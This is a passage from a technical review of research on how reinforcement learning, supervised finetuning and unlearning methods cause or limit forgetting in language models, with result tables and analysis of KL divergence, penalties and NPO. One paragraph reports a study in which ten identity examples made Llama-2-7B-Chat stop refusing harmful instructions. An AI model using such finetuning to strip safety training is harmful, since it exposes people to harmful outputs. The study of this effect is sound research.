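| Weights, importance-weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Internal activations, $L_2$ | 0.55 |
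| Internal activations, $L_1$ | 0.52 |

The importance-weighted distance, which EWC penalizes, predicted the loss of old abilities surprisingly badly. It should track that loss closely when the weights change only a little, so finetuning may have moved them too far for the approximation to hold.

They also tested the popular idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. Fewer weights appeared to change because the software used a low-precision number format that rounded very small updates to zero. Training with a more precise format changed weights throughout the network and gave identical performance.

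On-policy training tends to keep the KL divergence small because it builds on answers the model already gives. Suppose any even label is correct for an even digit, and the network starts with probabilities of 0.5 for the label 0, 0.2 for 2, 0.1 for 4, and 0.2 for the odd labels combined. Keeping only the correct labels and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The KL divergence from the starting model, with the new distribution as $P$, is then 0.22, the smallest possible for a network that is always correct. SFT on data that label every even digit as 0 would raise the divergence to 0.69 without improving accuracy further.

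Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to this closest solution under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. In practice, softmax updates favor the most likely correct answer, so training ends somewhat farther away. Their proof starts from rewards of 1 and 0, and it covers penalties only by arguing that a baseline doesn't change the average update.

If the KL divergence determines forgetting, penalties matter only when they move the model farther than necessary. Two further results from the toy problem support this view. A network trained by SFT on the closest possible set of correct labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. And a student network trained by SFT on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning network had the same trade-off as its teacher. The student received no penalties, so the teacher's limited forgetting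 doesn't seem to have depended on them.

### Where KL divergence falls short

For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.71 for the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting, and they attribute the remaining variation to measurement noise. Chen and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, which would give an $R^2$ of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit.

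The relation between divergence and forgetting varies by task. Llama-3.2-1B lost 26.2 points on other tasks after SFT on IFEval, with a divergence of 61, and 24.2 points after SFT on Countdown, with a divergence of 1,255. Even on one task, a smaller divergence can come with more forgetting. After training on MMLU, SFT on the starting model's answers gave a smaller divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (39 compared with 48) but more forgetting (34.6 points compared with 28.9). GRPO always had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop, so divergence separates reinforcement learning from SFT much better than it ranks different kinds of SFT.

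Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They searched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for its circuit for answering chemistry questions, meaning a subset of attention heads that is enough to reproduce the model's answers. Attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another. When the researchers repeated the search after training, the SFT model had kept about 52% of the original circuit's heads and the reinforcement-learning model about 68%. The reinforcement-learning model also retained more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger.

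This is weaker evidence against the KL account than it may seem. The rule that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed uses divergence measured on prompts from the new task, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the benchmarks for old abilities. They also trained the reinforcement-learning model on top of the SFT model, so its divergence includes the effects of both stages.

The circuit results are hard to interpret because each circuit contained roughly half of the model's 576 heads, so even two unrelated circuits would overlap a great deal. By chance, the SFT circuit would contain 46% of the original heads and the reinforcement-learning circuit 51%. The observed SFT figure of 52% therefore looks close to random, and it would help to know how well two searches of the same model agree. The circuit is also for chemistry, the training task, so its survival is weak evidence about translation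 or conversation. The experiment did not vary the penalties either.

### Models that read images

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in sequence on seven question-answering tasks with images, ranging from geometry to medical pathology. They compared SFT with three reinforcement-learning methods: GRPO; RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others; and ReMax, which compares an attempt with the model's most likely answer. The table shows scores on three general benchmarks when the model reasoned before answering. MMMU tests college-level questions with images, MMLU-Pro tests difficult academic questions, and POPE tests whether the model reports objects that aren't in a picture.

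| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | GRPO | RLOO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 52.1% | 40.1% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 48.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.5% | 30.6% | 48.3% | 45.1% | 35.4% |
| POPE | 86.6% | 81.4% | 88.5% | 88.2% | 85.2% |

GRPO improved all three scores, so its penalties did no net harm to these abilities. ReMax, however, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro, so training on the model's own answers doesn't always preserve other abilities. All three methods penalize failures, and their different baselines shouldn't change the average on-policy update, so extra noise is one possible cause of the loss. When the model answered without reasoning first, the ReMax score rose from 40.0% to 41.0% instead of falling. The model had evidently kept most of its knowledge, and the damage was to how it reasoned or presented its answer.

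In this experiment, the learning rate for SFT was ten times that for GRPO, the reinforcement learning method. The model also learned some of the new tasks much better with SFT, reaching 62.2% on pathology questions compared with 41.3% with GRPO. Some of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from having changed the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by trying overlapping ranges of learning rates and comparing models with similar gains.

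Researchers disagree about what Lai and colleagues claim. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the paper as crediting negative examples for the low forgetting, and Chen and colleagues describe it as crediting a type of advantage estimate. The theorem in the paper instead credits the variance of the reward. It measures the risk of forgetting from an update $g$ as $g^\top F g$, where $F$ is the Fisher information for the old tasks, and finds that

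$$\text{average risk of a reinforcement-learning update} \;\approx\; \mathrm{Var}(r)\times \text{risk of an SFT update}$$

The variance of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25. It is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails on a question, so training concentrates updates on questions where the outcome varies. The formula squares the advantage, so negative examples are neither especially protective nor especially harmful in this theorem.

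The theorem doesn't explain GRPO's results. It assumes the advantage is the reward minus its mean, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. This division makes the average squared advantage 1 whenever the rewards in a group vary, so the factor of at most 0.25 no longer applies. RLOO is closer to the theorem's assumptions, yet GRPO preserved the general benchmarks better.

Lai and colleagues also tried GRPO without its KL penalty. Training became unstable, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The final model retained the seven training tasks almost as well, but its POPE score fell from 86.6% to 74.2% when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, the score rose from 82.2% to 87.6%. So the KL penalty protected an ability that the average over training tasks didn't reflect, but the experiment doesn't show whether rewards or negative updates caused the damage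 when the penalty was removed.

### Reinforcement learning before any SFT

Most of these experiments started from models that had already been through SFT and other finetuning, which might have made them unusually robust. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining a one-billion-parameter model and applying GRPO directly to checkpoints saved along the way. GRPO on mathematics problems left scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics essentially unchanged. SFT on the same problems lowered those scores by 4 to 8 points on average, even with many different solutions to each problem.

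Bansal and colleagues also combined SFT and GRPO by averaging their updates at every step. The combined training preserved scores on general benchmarks about as well as GRPO alone. They suggest that the reinforcement-learning signal keeps the model near its starting point. But averaging also halves each SFT update, and smaller SFT updates might have caused less forgetting by themselves.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found a similar result when they used GRPO to train robot models on a sequence of tasks. The models turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, and took no special measures against forgetting. Success on earlier tasks fell by at most one percentage point on average in three sets of tasks. Success on tasks left out of training rose from 51.5% to 57.1%, from 19.6% to 25.4%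 and from 83.4% to 86.6%. Those tasks resemble the training tasks, so they are a weaker test of unrelated abilities than a language benchmark. Removing LoRA, the large pretrained model or on-policy training increased forgetting, so the protection did not come from on-policy data alone.

GRPO penalized failures in all of these runs, and in most of them rewards and penalties together had little or no measurable effect on the model's other abilities. The experiments don't show whether penalties alone would be harmless, because the effects of rewards and penalties on the weights may partly cancel. For someone using ordinary on-policy GRPO, however, the combined effect is the relevant one.

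### The experiment still missing

No experiment described here compares training a large model with and without negative updates while controlling for both the gain on the new task and the KL divergence. The language models trained with reinforcement learning had at most eight billion parameters, and the runs were short. Chen and colleagues made two passes over at most 13,000 prompts, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero run sampled attempts at more than 330,000 prompts, counting repeats. Small losses that accumulate during training could go unnoticed in the shorter runs.

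A suitable experiment would start two sets of runs from the same large model and the same prompts, and set all negative advantages to zero in one set. Each set would need several learning rates and many saved checkpoints, so that researchers could compare models with equal accuracy on the new task and, separately, models with equal KL divergence from the original model. For example, at equal accuracy the model might lose three points on a Portuguese test with penalties and one point without, while at equal divergence it loses two points either way. In that case, penalties would do harm by moving the model farther, and anything that limited the movement should help. If a gap remained at equal divergence, the penalties would be doing damage that KL divergence doesn't capture, and a remedy would have to change the penalties themselves.

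The same design should include training on older attempts, for example by using each batch for 1, 16 or 250 updates. Theory predicts little difference between the two sets when attempts are fresh, so an experiment without older attempts could miss the conditions in which penalties matter most.

The tests would also have to be large. If accuracy is near 50%, detecting a one-point difference between two models at two standard errors takes about 20,000 independent questions per model. Giving both models the same questions reduces that number, but researchers would still need to repeat the training runs to separate the effect of penalties from ordinary variation between runs. Testing with and without reasoning, and after brief retraining, would help distinguish lost knowledge from changes like the one in ReMax.

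A first step that takes less compute is to adapt a method Shenfeld and colleagues used on their toy network. At each training step, they compared the direction of the update with the direction that would most increase the loss on clothing pictures. Updates that caused a larger KL change aligned more closely with that direction. Making this comparison separately for the parts of a GRPO update that come from successes and failures would show which part pushes toward forgetting at that step, without a second training run.

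## Losses reported in released models and attempts to reverse them

Some released reasoning models score far below their starting models on tasks outside their training. Their developers usually combined several kinds of training, so these losses are harder to trace to one cause than losses in controlled experiments.

### Reasoning models that read images

*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared open reasoning models with the general-purpose models they came from. The table covers Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three released models derived from it, and one that Phan and colleagues trained with GRPO on mathematics and questions about images and charts. LISA tests whether a model can locate the object that a sentence describes, OCRBench v2 tests reading text in images, AI2D has multiple-choice questions about science diagrams, and MathVision tests mathematics with pictures.

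| Model | LISA | OCRBench v2 | AI2D | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (start) | 65.1 | 39.5 | 67.6 | 9.5 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 63.1 | 40.2 | 75.5 | 11.2 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 47.3 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 18.8 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | 42.7 | 28.3 | 59.9 | 5.6 |
| Phan and colleagues' reasoning-only model | 57.6 | 38.6 | 75.0 | 24.9 |

OpenVLThinker-7B lost 22 points at locating objects and Vision-R1-7B lost 18. VLAA-Thinker-7B lost only 2, and it improved on seven of the nine benchmarks in the full comparison. On a separate set of perception and robustness tests, reasoning models generally did worse than the models they were trained from. MiMo-VL-7B-RL was an exception, and Phan and colleagues tentatively attribute this to reinforcement learning that also covered abilities other than reasoning.

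Some of these scores can't be measuring lost ability. Vision-R1-7B would have scored far above zero on AI2D by guessing, so its answers must have been in a form the scoring software didn't accept. OpenVLThinker-7B, a reasoning model, scored below its starting model even on mathematics, which also suggests a mismatch with the test's prompts. The problem affects starting models too. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 6.2% on the multiple-choice test ScienceQA, well below chance, and about 65% after reinforcement learning that included similar questions.

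The reasoning-only model is better evidence, because Phan and colleagues controlled its training. They trained it with GRPO for 500 steps without a KL penalty. It lost 7.6 points on LISA and about one point on OCRBench v2, but improved on the other seven benchmarks. Reasoning before answering may explain part of the LISA loss. When Phan and colleagues trained another model directly on locating objects, its reasoning shrank from several hundred characters to a few dozen, even though the reward encouraged reasoning. Long reasoning evidently didn't help with that task and may have hurt.

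Phan and colleagues also describe a loss of faithfulness in open reasoning models, and cite earlier studies that found more hallucination after reasoning-focused training.

### The habit of saying "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured a related loss. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then gave them questions with no answer. Some were mathematics problems from which an AI model had removed a necessary fact, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Every mathematics problem in their dataset came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

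All four models declined to answer much less often after training, some by more than 80%. Shi and colleagues repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, which earned the reward only if the model refused. The table shows how often each model declined to answer and its accuracy on the answerable problems of AMC23.

| Model and training data | Declined unanswerable mathematics | Declined unanswerable factual questions | AMC23 accuracy |
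|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10% unanswerable | 73% | 94% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary | 2% | 9% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 10% unanswerable | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10% unanswerable | 75% | 70% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ordinary | 0% | 16% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 10% unanswerable | 1% | 35% | 47% |

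The new data worked for the three larger models, though they lost some accuracy. On MATH-500, a larger test, accuracy was unchanged for three of the four models and fell by three points for Llama. The near-perfect refusal rates on factual questions should be read with some caution, because Shi and colleagues didn't test answerable factual questions, and a model that had learned to decline every factual question would score 100%.

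On an answerable problem, a refusal earns the same zero reward as a wrong answer, so training discourages refusals directly. The damage is that the model also refuses less often when declining is right. In the pump example, by contrast, the catalogue search was a correct step penalized because of a mistake elsewhere in the trajectory.

Even here, removing the penalties wouldn't necessarily help, because training only on successes has the same average effect as training only on failures when the samples are fresh. Both shift probability from refusals to the correct answers that earn the reward. The direct remedy is to change which questions the model is rewarded for declining.

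### Full and low-rank finetuning

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics more than halved Qwen3-14B's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, in its long-reasoning "thinking" mode. That run changed all the weights. Runs that trained only LoRA's small added matrices showed no loss, and neither did a run that trained the model to match a teacher's output probabilities.

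| Training | AIME score | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (14B) | 45.8% | – |
| Reinforcement learning, all weights (14B) | 22.2% | 200 |
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA (14B) | 46.7% | 100 |
| Distillation from a teacher (14B) | 47.5% | 200 |
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA (32B) | 52.5% | 100 |

Each score is an average over three or four random seeds, and the drop to 22.2% is far larger than the variation between seeds. The seeds seem to be for repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't show whether a second training run would lose as much.

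Verma warns that the comparison changes more than one thing, since the 32-billion-parameter model is larger and distillation has a different objective. The two 14-billion-parameter reinforcement-learning runs are the closest pair, but the full run had twice as many steps, and the LoRA run stored the original weights in a compressed four-bit format. A LoRA run of 200 steps might have lost some ability too.

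Verma attributes the loss to changes in the layers that convert tokens to and from the network's internal vectors, which LoRA did not change. Repeating the full run with those layers frozen would test this. Verma also describes the thinking ability as "erased", but the evidence is a score in one mode with a fixed limit on answer length. As Verma notes, the same model can look fine when it answers without thinking, so the ability may only have become harder to use.

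### Skills the model may never have had

A low score after reinforcement learning is a loss only if the starting model scored higher. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, tested released reasoning models on conversation and writing. UniReason-Qwen3-14B, trained on mathematics, scored 1.2 on WritingBench, compared with 7.2 for the ordinary assistant version of Qwen3-14B. However, UniReason started from the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, so this comparison does not show that UniReason lost writing ability.

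Zeng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base twice with the same settings, once on reasoning problems alone and once with everyday requests mixed in. After 450 steps, the two versions did about equally well at mathematics and science. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the reasoning-only version scored 71.5 and the mixed version scored 84.8. This gap shows that training on everyday requests helped, but it doesn't show that training on reasoning did any damage.

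None of these comparisons isolates negative updates. The released models differ from their starting models in data, prompts and rewards, and often in earlier finetuning. The controlled runs by Phan, Shi and Verma don't separate penalties from rewards. Verma's comparison is mild evidence that penalties alone aren't enough to cause a loss, because reinforcement learning with LoRA normally penalizes failures too.

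### Mathematics lost and restored

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. They made only one update per batch of attempts, so the training was on-policy. They then tried to repair the model with a short "refresh" of 135 steps on mathematics.

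| Latest stage | Mathematics | Programming | Question answering | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Programming | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| Mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| Question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Creative writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| Mathematics refresh | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |

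The mathematics score had reached 66.49 before the two later stages, which lowered it by 8.83 points, more than the 6.86 points the mathematics stage had added. The refresh restored 8.38 points and barely changed the other scores. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small differences may be noise. In a second model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, question-answering training lowered the mathematics score by only 0.6 points, and a 45-step refresh more than recovered the loss.

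The damage depended on which tasks were trained and in what order. Training on creative writing directly after mathematics left the mathematics score at 67.16, slightly above the 66.84 of a model trained on mathematics alone. Training on mathematics after question answering lowered the question answering score by only 0.3 points. All these stages used the same algorithm and settings, so the presence of penalties doesn't explain why training on question answering lowered the mathematics score when training on creative writing didn't.

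The gradients for the whole model didn't predict the damage either. Ding and colleagues found that the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero, meaning the gradients were nearly at right angles. To first order, training on one task should therefore have had little effect on the other. But the gradients pointed in similar directions in some parts of the network and opposing directions in others, and such differences can cancel out in a measurement of the whole model. The damage could also come from the second-order curvature term, which doesn't depend on the angle between the gradients. Ding and colleagues took these measurements while training one model on all four tasks at once, so the angles may have been different in the run where the model lost mathematical ability.

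They then listed, for each task, the 10% of individual units in the network's layers that training had changed most and the 10% that were most active when the model did the task. For any two tasks, the units on both lists of most-changed units made up less than 19% of all the units on the two lists combined, compared with about 5% for random lists. The overlap between the lists of most active units for mathematics and question answering was much higher, at 51.5%. Training on question answering therefore mostly changed different units from training on mathematics, but the two tasks used many of the same units.

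Ding and colleagues tested whether such units caused the damage by resetting some of them to their values from before the question-answering stage, without further training. They chose units that were active in both tasks, had changed a lot during question-answering training, and had moved in opposite directions during training on the two tasks. Resetting 1.3% of the units recovered 20% of the lost mathematics score, while resetting the same number at random recovered none. Resetting a broader selection of 9.8%, which included parts of the attention layers, recovered 57% and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13 points. They report no random comparison for the larger selection.

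Resetting units shows where much of the damage was, but not whether the damaged model still had the ability. The restored values came from a saved copy of the earlier model, so they could have brought back an ability that the damaged model had lost completely.

### Hidden facts and erased facts

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused every request in a test of harmful instructions, but refused none after ten passes through ten examples that gave it a new identity. The paper argues that ten examples are unlikely to have undone safety training on roughly 100,000. It calls this sudden loss "spurious forgetting", in which the model keeps the underlying knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Brief training on a few old examples can reverse the loss.

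In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) reported a loss that partly reversed without any old examples. They trained a small language model on invented biographies until it could recall all the facts, then finetuned it only on new people. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly and permanently declined.

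They explain this with a simplified network in which each fact has an input vector, called a key, made of a part shared by all facts and a part of its own. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the key that is common to all facts. Training on new facts then moves the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact at a rate of approximately

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their hidden states. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all their hidden states shift together. If the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, the shift raises the logits of that part for every question.

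Suppose the right answer to an old question has a logit of 5, a wrong old answer has 3 and a typical new answer has 1. A shift that adds 6 to the logits of new answers raises the typical one to 7, so the model gives a new answer. The right answer is still 2 above the wrong old one, so removing the shift would restore it. In the simplified network, the right answer stayed above the other old answers for most of the old facts, even when recall was at its lowest.

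The shift shrinks again because the network rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. A large shared part leaves little room for what distinguishes one new fact from another, so training reduces the shared part once the model has learned those distinctions. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting decline.

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation by subtracting the common shift from the trained language model, which eliminated the collapse. In a larger pretrained model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts without reducing accuracy on the new ones. But when the new answers were spread across the same range as all the old ones, the loss was steady, with no sudden collapse to reverse.

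These experiments used supervised training on facts, without negative updates. Reinforcement learning on mathematics might produce a similar shift, since nearly every rewarded answer has the same form. Such a shift would fit the AI2D score of zero, but nobody has tested Palit and colleagues' explanation on those models.

### Recently learned skills go first

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found a pattern in which abilities finetuning damages. They finetuned four assistant models on documents, including 5,000 invented news articles, and tested seven abilities that the documents didn't cover. They also tested the base models that developers had turned into these assistants through additional training, called post-training. The table shows results on six of the seven benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B.

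| Benchmark | Base model | After post-training | After finetuning on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 57.2% | 80.7% | 65.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 27.4% | 49.9% | 24.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.5% | 53.7% | 52.3% |
| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 38.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.1% | 30.3% | 28.4% |

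The three skills that post-training had improved most also declined most. Across the seven benchmarks, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth, Qwen3-8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that finetuning moves a model back toward its base version.

The correlations probably overstate the pattern somewhat. The gain and the loss both depend on the post-trained score, so a lucky result on that test makes both look larger. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25% and a model at 30% had little to lose. Qwen3-8B also did not fit the pattern on MMLU-Pro, where its base version outscored the assistant, yet finetuning on the news articles lowered the score further. Still, losses of 9 to 25 points on three post-trained skills are too large to be artifacts of this kind.

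This was supervised finetuning, so post-trained skills can be fragile even without penalties. Ding and colleagues' run fits the same pattern, since its later stages removed about as much mathematics performance as the most recent mathematics training had added. Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that LoRA reduced forgetting but usually taught the model less of the new material. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.5% on mathematics with LoRA and 24.5% without it, but on questions about the news it scored 35.6% with LoRA and 40.9% without it. Verma's LoRA run may likewise have preserved the AIME score partly by changing the model less.

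### What a quick recovery proves

If retraining on a few examples restores an ability, that is good evidence that the ability was only suppressed. The evidence is weaker when the retraining set is larger, because the model may be learning the skill again.

Ding and colleagues' mathematics refresh gained 8.38 points in 135 steps, whereas the original mathematics stage gained 6.86 points in 180. Recovery was therefore faster than first learning, but not by as much as one would expect if the skill had been intact and only hidden. The true difference may be larger, because the step counts mark the best checkpoint in each stage and most of the recovery came early in the refresh. A useful control would be to give the same 135 steps of training to the model from before its first mathematics stage, which started from a similar score of 59.63. If that model improved just as quickly, the refresh would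 not be evidence that any of the original learning had survived.

A model's average score can recover fully even if some abilities are permanently lost. A model that could solve problems A and B before the damage may solve B and C after the refresh, with the same score. Comparing results problem by problem would reveal this, as would testing facts or methods that the retraining data leave out. An unsuitable learning rate or a poor choice of examples could also slow recovery, so slow recovery doesn't prove that an ability was erased.

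Recovery also doesn't help determine whether rewards or penalties caused the loss. Either can hide an ability by making some other response more likely, or overwrite it by changing the weights it depends on.

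## Trials of limited penalties, including unlikelihood objectives

If penalties cause some of these declines in ability, limiting the penalties should reduce the declines. One method uses a loss whose effect shrinks as the unwanted token becomes less likely. Others weaken or remove the penalty on whole trajectories.

### Three losses for the same token

Let $p$ be the probability of the penalized token. Policy-gradient training lowers $\log p$, which lowers the token's logit by $\eta(1-p)$. The unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, lowers the logit by $\eta p$. Minimizing $p$ itself lowers it by $\eta p(1-p)$. The table shows each decrease for $\eta = 1$.

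| Probability of the token | Lowering $\log p$ | Unlikelihood loss | Lowering $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The three gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The unlikelihood gradient is $p/(1-p)$ times the gradient of $\log p$, and the gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. Limiting the penalty therefore shrinks the harmful steps on rare tokens, as the earlier three-token example showed for lowering $p$, but it doesn't send the lost probability to better tokens.

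The difference grows when training repeats the same penalty. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the unwanted one starts with probability 0.01, and training penalizes it 1,000 times with $\eta = 0.01$. Under the unlikelihood loss, its probability falls to about 0.008. Lowering $\log p$ reduces it to about 2 in 100 billion, and it keeps falling by the same proportion with each further penalty.

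On-policy sampling also limits how hard a penalty pushes a token down. The model samples the token with probability $p$, and each sample pushes its logit down by $1-p$, so the average push is $p(1-p)$, the same as for lowering $p$ directly. Unlimited penalties therefore matter mainly off-policy.

The unlikelihood loss has a serious drawback for shared steps that already have a high probability. A bracket in the pump example's tool call, for instance, has a probability of 0.99 and one alternative. One step of lowering $\log p$ barely changes that probability, while one step of the unlikelihood loss lowers it to 0.93. Applied to every token of a failed trajectory, the unlikelihood loss would push hardest on the steps the model has learned best. It suits cases where someone has already identified the bad token.

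### Unlikelihood training

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss because language models repeated themselves when they always chose the most likely next token. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in one model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

Their training objective for each position is

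$$-\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c} \log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the correct next token, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over unwanted tokens $c$. The unwanted tokens are those that have already appeared in the text, except the correct one. In a second version, the model writes its own continuation, and training penalizes only the tokens that belong to a repeated phrase. Half the updates in that version use the original next-token objective. Fewer than 1,500 updates were enough to reduce repetition substantially.

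Welleck and colleagues report that the text became less repetitive and less dull while perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts human text, stayed about the same. Perplexity depends on many abilities, so this is some evidence that the penalties did no broad damage. But the training also kept rewarding correct predictions of human text, which could have repaired any damage, so the result doesn't show how much the limit on the penalty helped. Perplexity is also an average over ordinary text, so it could stay about the same even if the model lost a skill that such text rarely requires.

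### Unlearning: penalties with nothing to oppose them

Machine unlearning aims to remove selected knowledge from a trained model, usually for privacy or safety. Its simplest method, gradient ascent, only lowers the log-probability of a fixed set of texts. Wang and colleagues point out that this objective has no lower bound and no target. A log-probability can fall indefinitely, so the loss never reaches a minimum where training would stop, and the damage keeps growing.

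The same thing can happen in off-policy reinforcement learning. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, about 100% of a model's outputs became malformed when naive off-policy training kept penalizing old wrong answers. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) concludes that a model can learn from negative feedback alone only with a correct KL term and a reference model.

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds the reference model into the loss:

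$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Let $\Delta$ be the change in the answer's log-probability since the start of training. The gradient of the loss is the ordinary penalty's gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this weight is 1 at the start, 0.54 when $\Delta$ is −10 and 0.013 when $\Delta$ is −50. In a 500-token answer, $\Delta$ reaches −10 once the average token is only 2% less likely, so the penalty fades early on long answers.

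The weight starts at 1 no matter how improbable the answer initially was. NPO therefore limits how long training pushes on an answer, but it doesn't prevent squeezing when the answer contains tokens the model was already very unlikely to write.

### Damage to facts the model should keep

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how unlearning affects other knowledge. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster, using either an older dataset or their own, SUITE. SUITE's training data includes many examples of knowledge to keep, from other facts about the shuttle to questions that share only their form with those about the disaster.

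The table compares NPO with two other methods. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the facts to keep. JensUn++, the researchers' own method, teaches the model to refuse the unwanted questions instead of only making the old answers less likely. A target fact counts as known if the model reveals it in response to any version of the question.

| Method | Target facts known, older data | Other questions correct, older data | Target facts known, SUITE | Other questions correct, SUITE |
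|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 23.8% | 4% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 40.8% | 12% | 39.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 47.1% | 0% | 50.5% |

With the older data, NPO did much less damage than GradDiff. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 86% to 85% with NPO and to 64% with GradDiff. On unrelated questions phrased like the ones about the disaster, it fell from 36% to 26% with NPO and to 6% with GradDiff. Models trained with either method could also no longer say which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger".

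This is direct evidence about unrelated abilities, and on general knowledge it favors NPO's limited penalty. However, NPO also removed far fewer of the target facts, since other wordings still revealed 96% of them. With SUITE, GradDiff removed more of the target facts than NPO and preserved more of everything else. The choice of facts to keep therefore mattered at least as much as the limit on the penalty. These results cover one small model and one topic, and don't include gradient ascent by itself.

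JensUn++ may do less damage partly because its training specifies what the model should say instead. With a penalty alone, the model's existing probabilities determine what it says, and Peleg and colleagues found that models trained this way often produced gibberish or harmful false statements when asked about the forgotten topic.

### Negative-Only Policy Optimization

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. The paper covers tasks where a failed check proves an answer wrong but a passed check doesn't prove it right. In CodeContests, a set of programming problems, problems had about two public tests on average, compared with 12 in the full set. Of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests, 21% were still wrong. On TACO, another programming benchmark, the figure was 65%.

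Ordinary GRPO would reward these wrong programs. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) gives no direct reward for passing and trains only on failures. It applies the NPO loss to each failed attempt and multiplies it by the share of attempts in the group that passed:

$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,:\,r_i=0} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(y_i)$$

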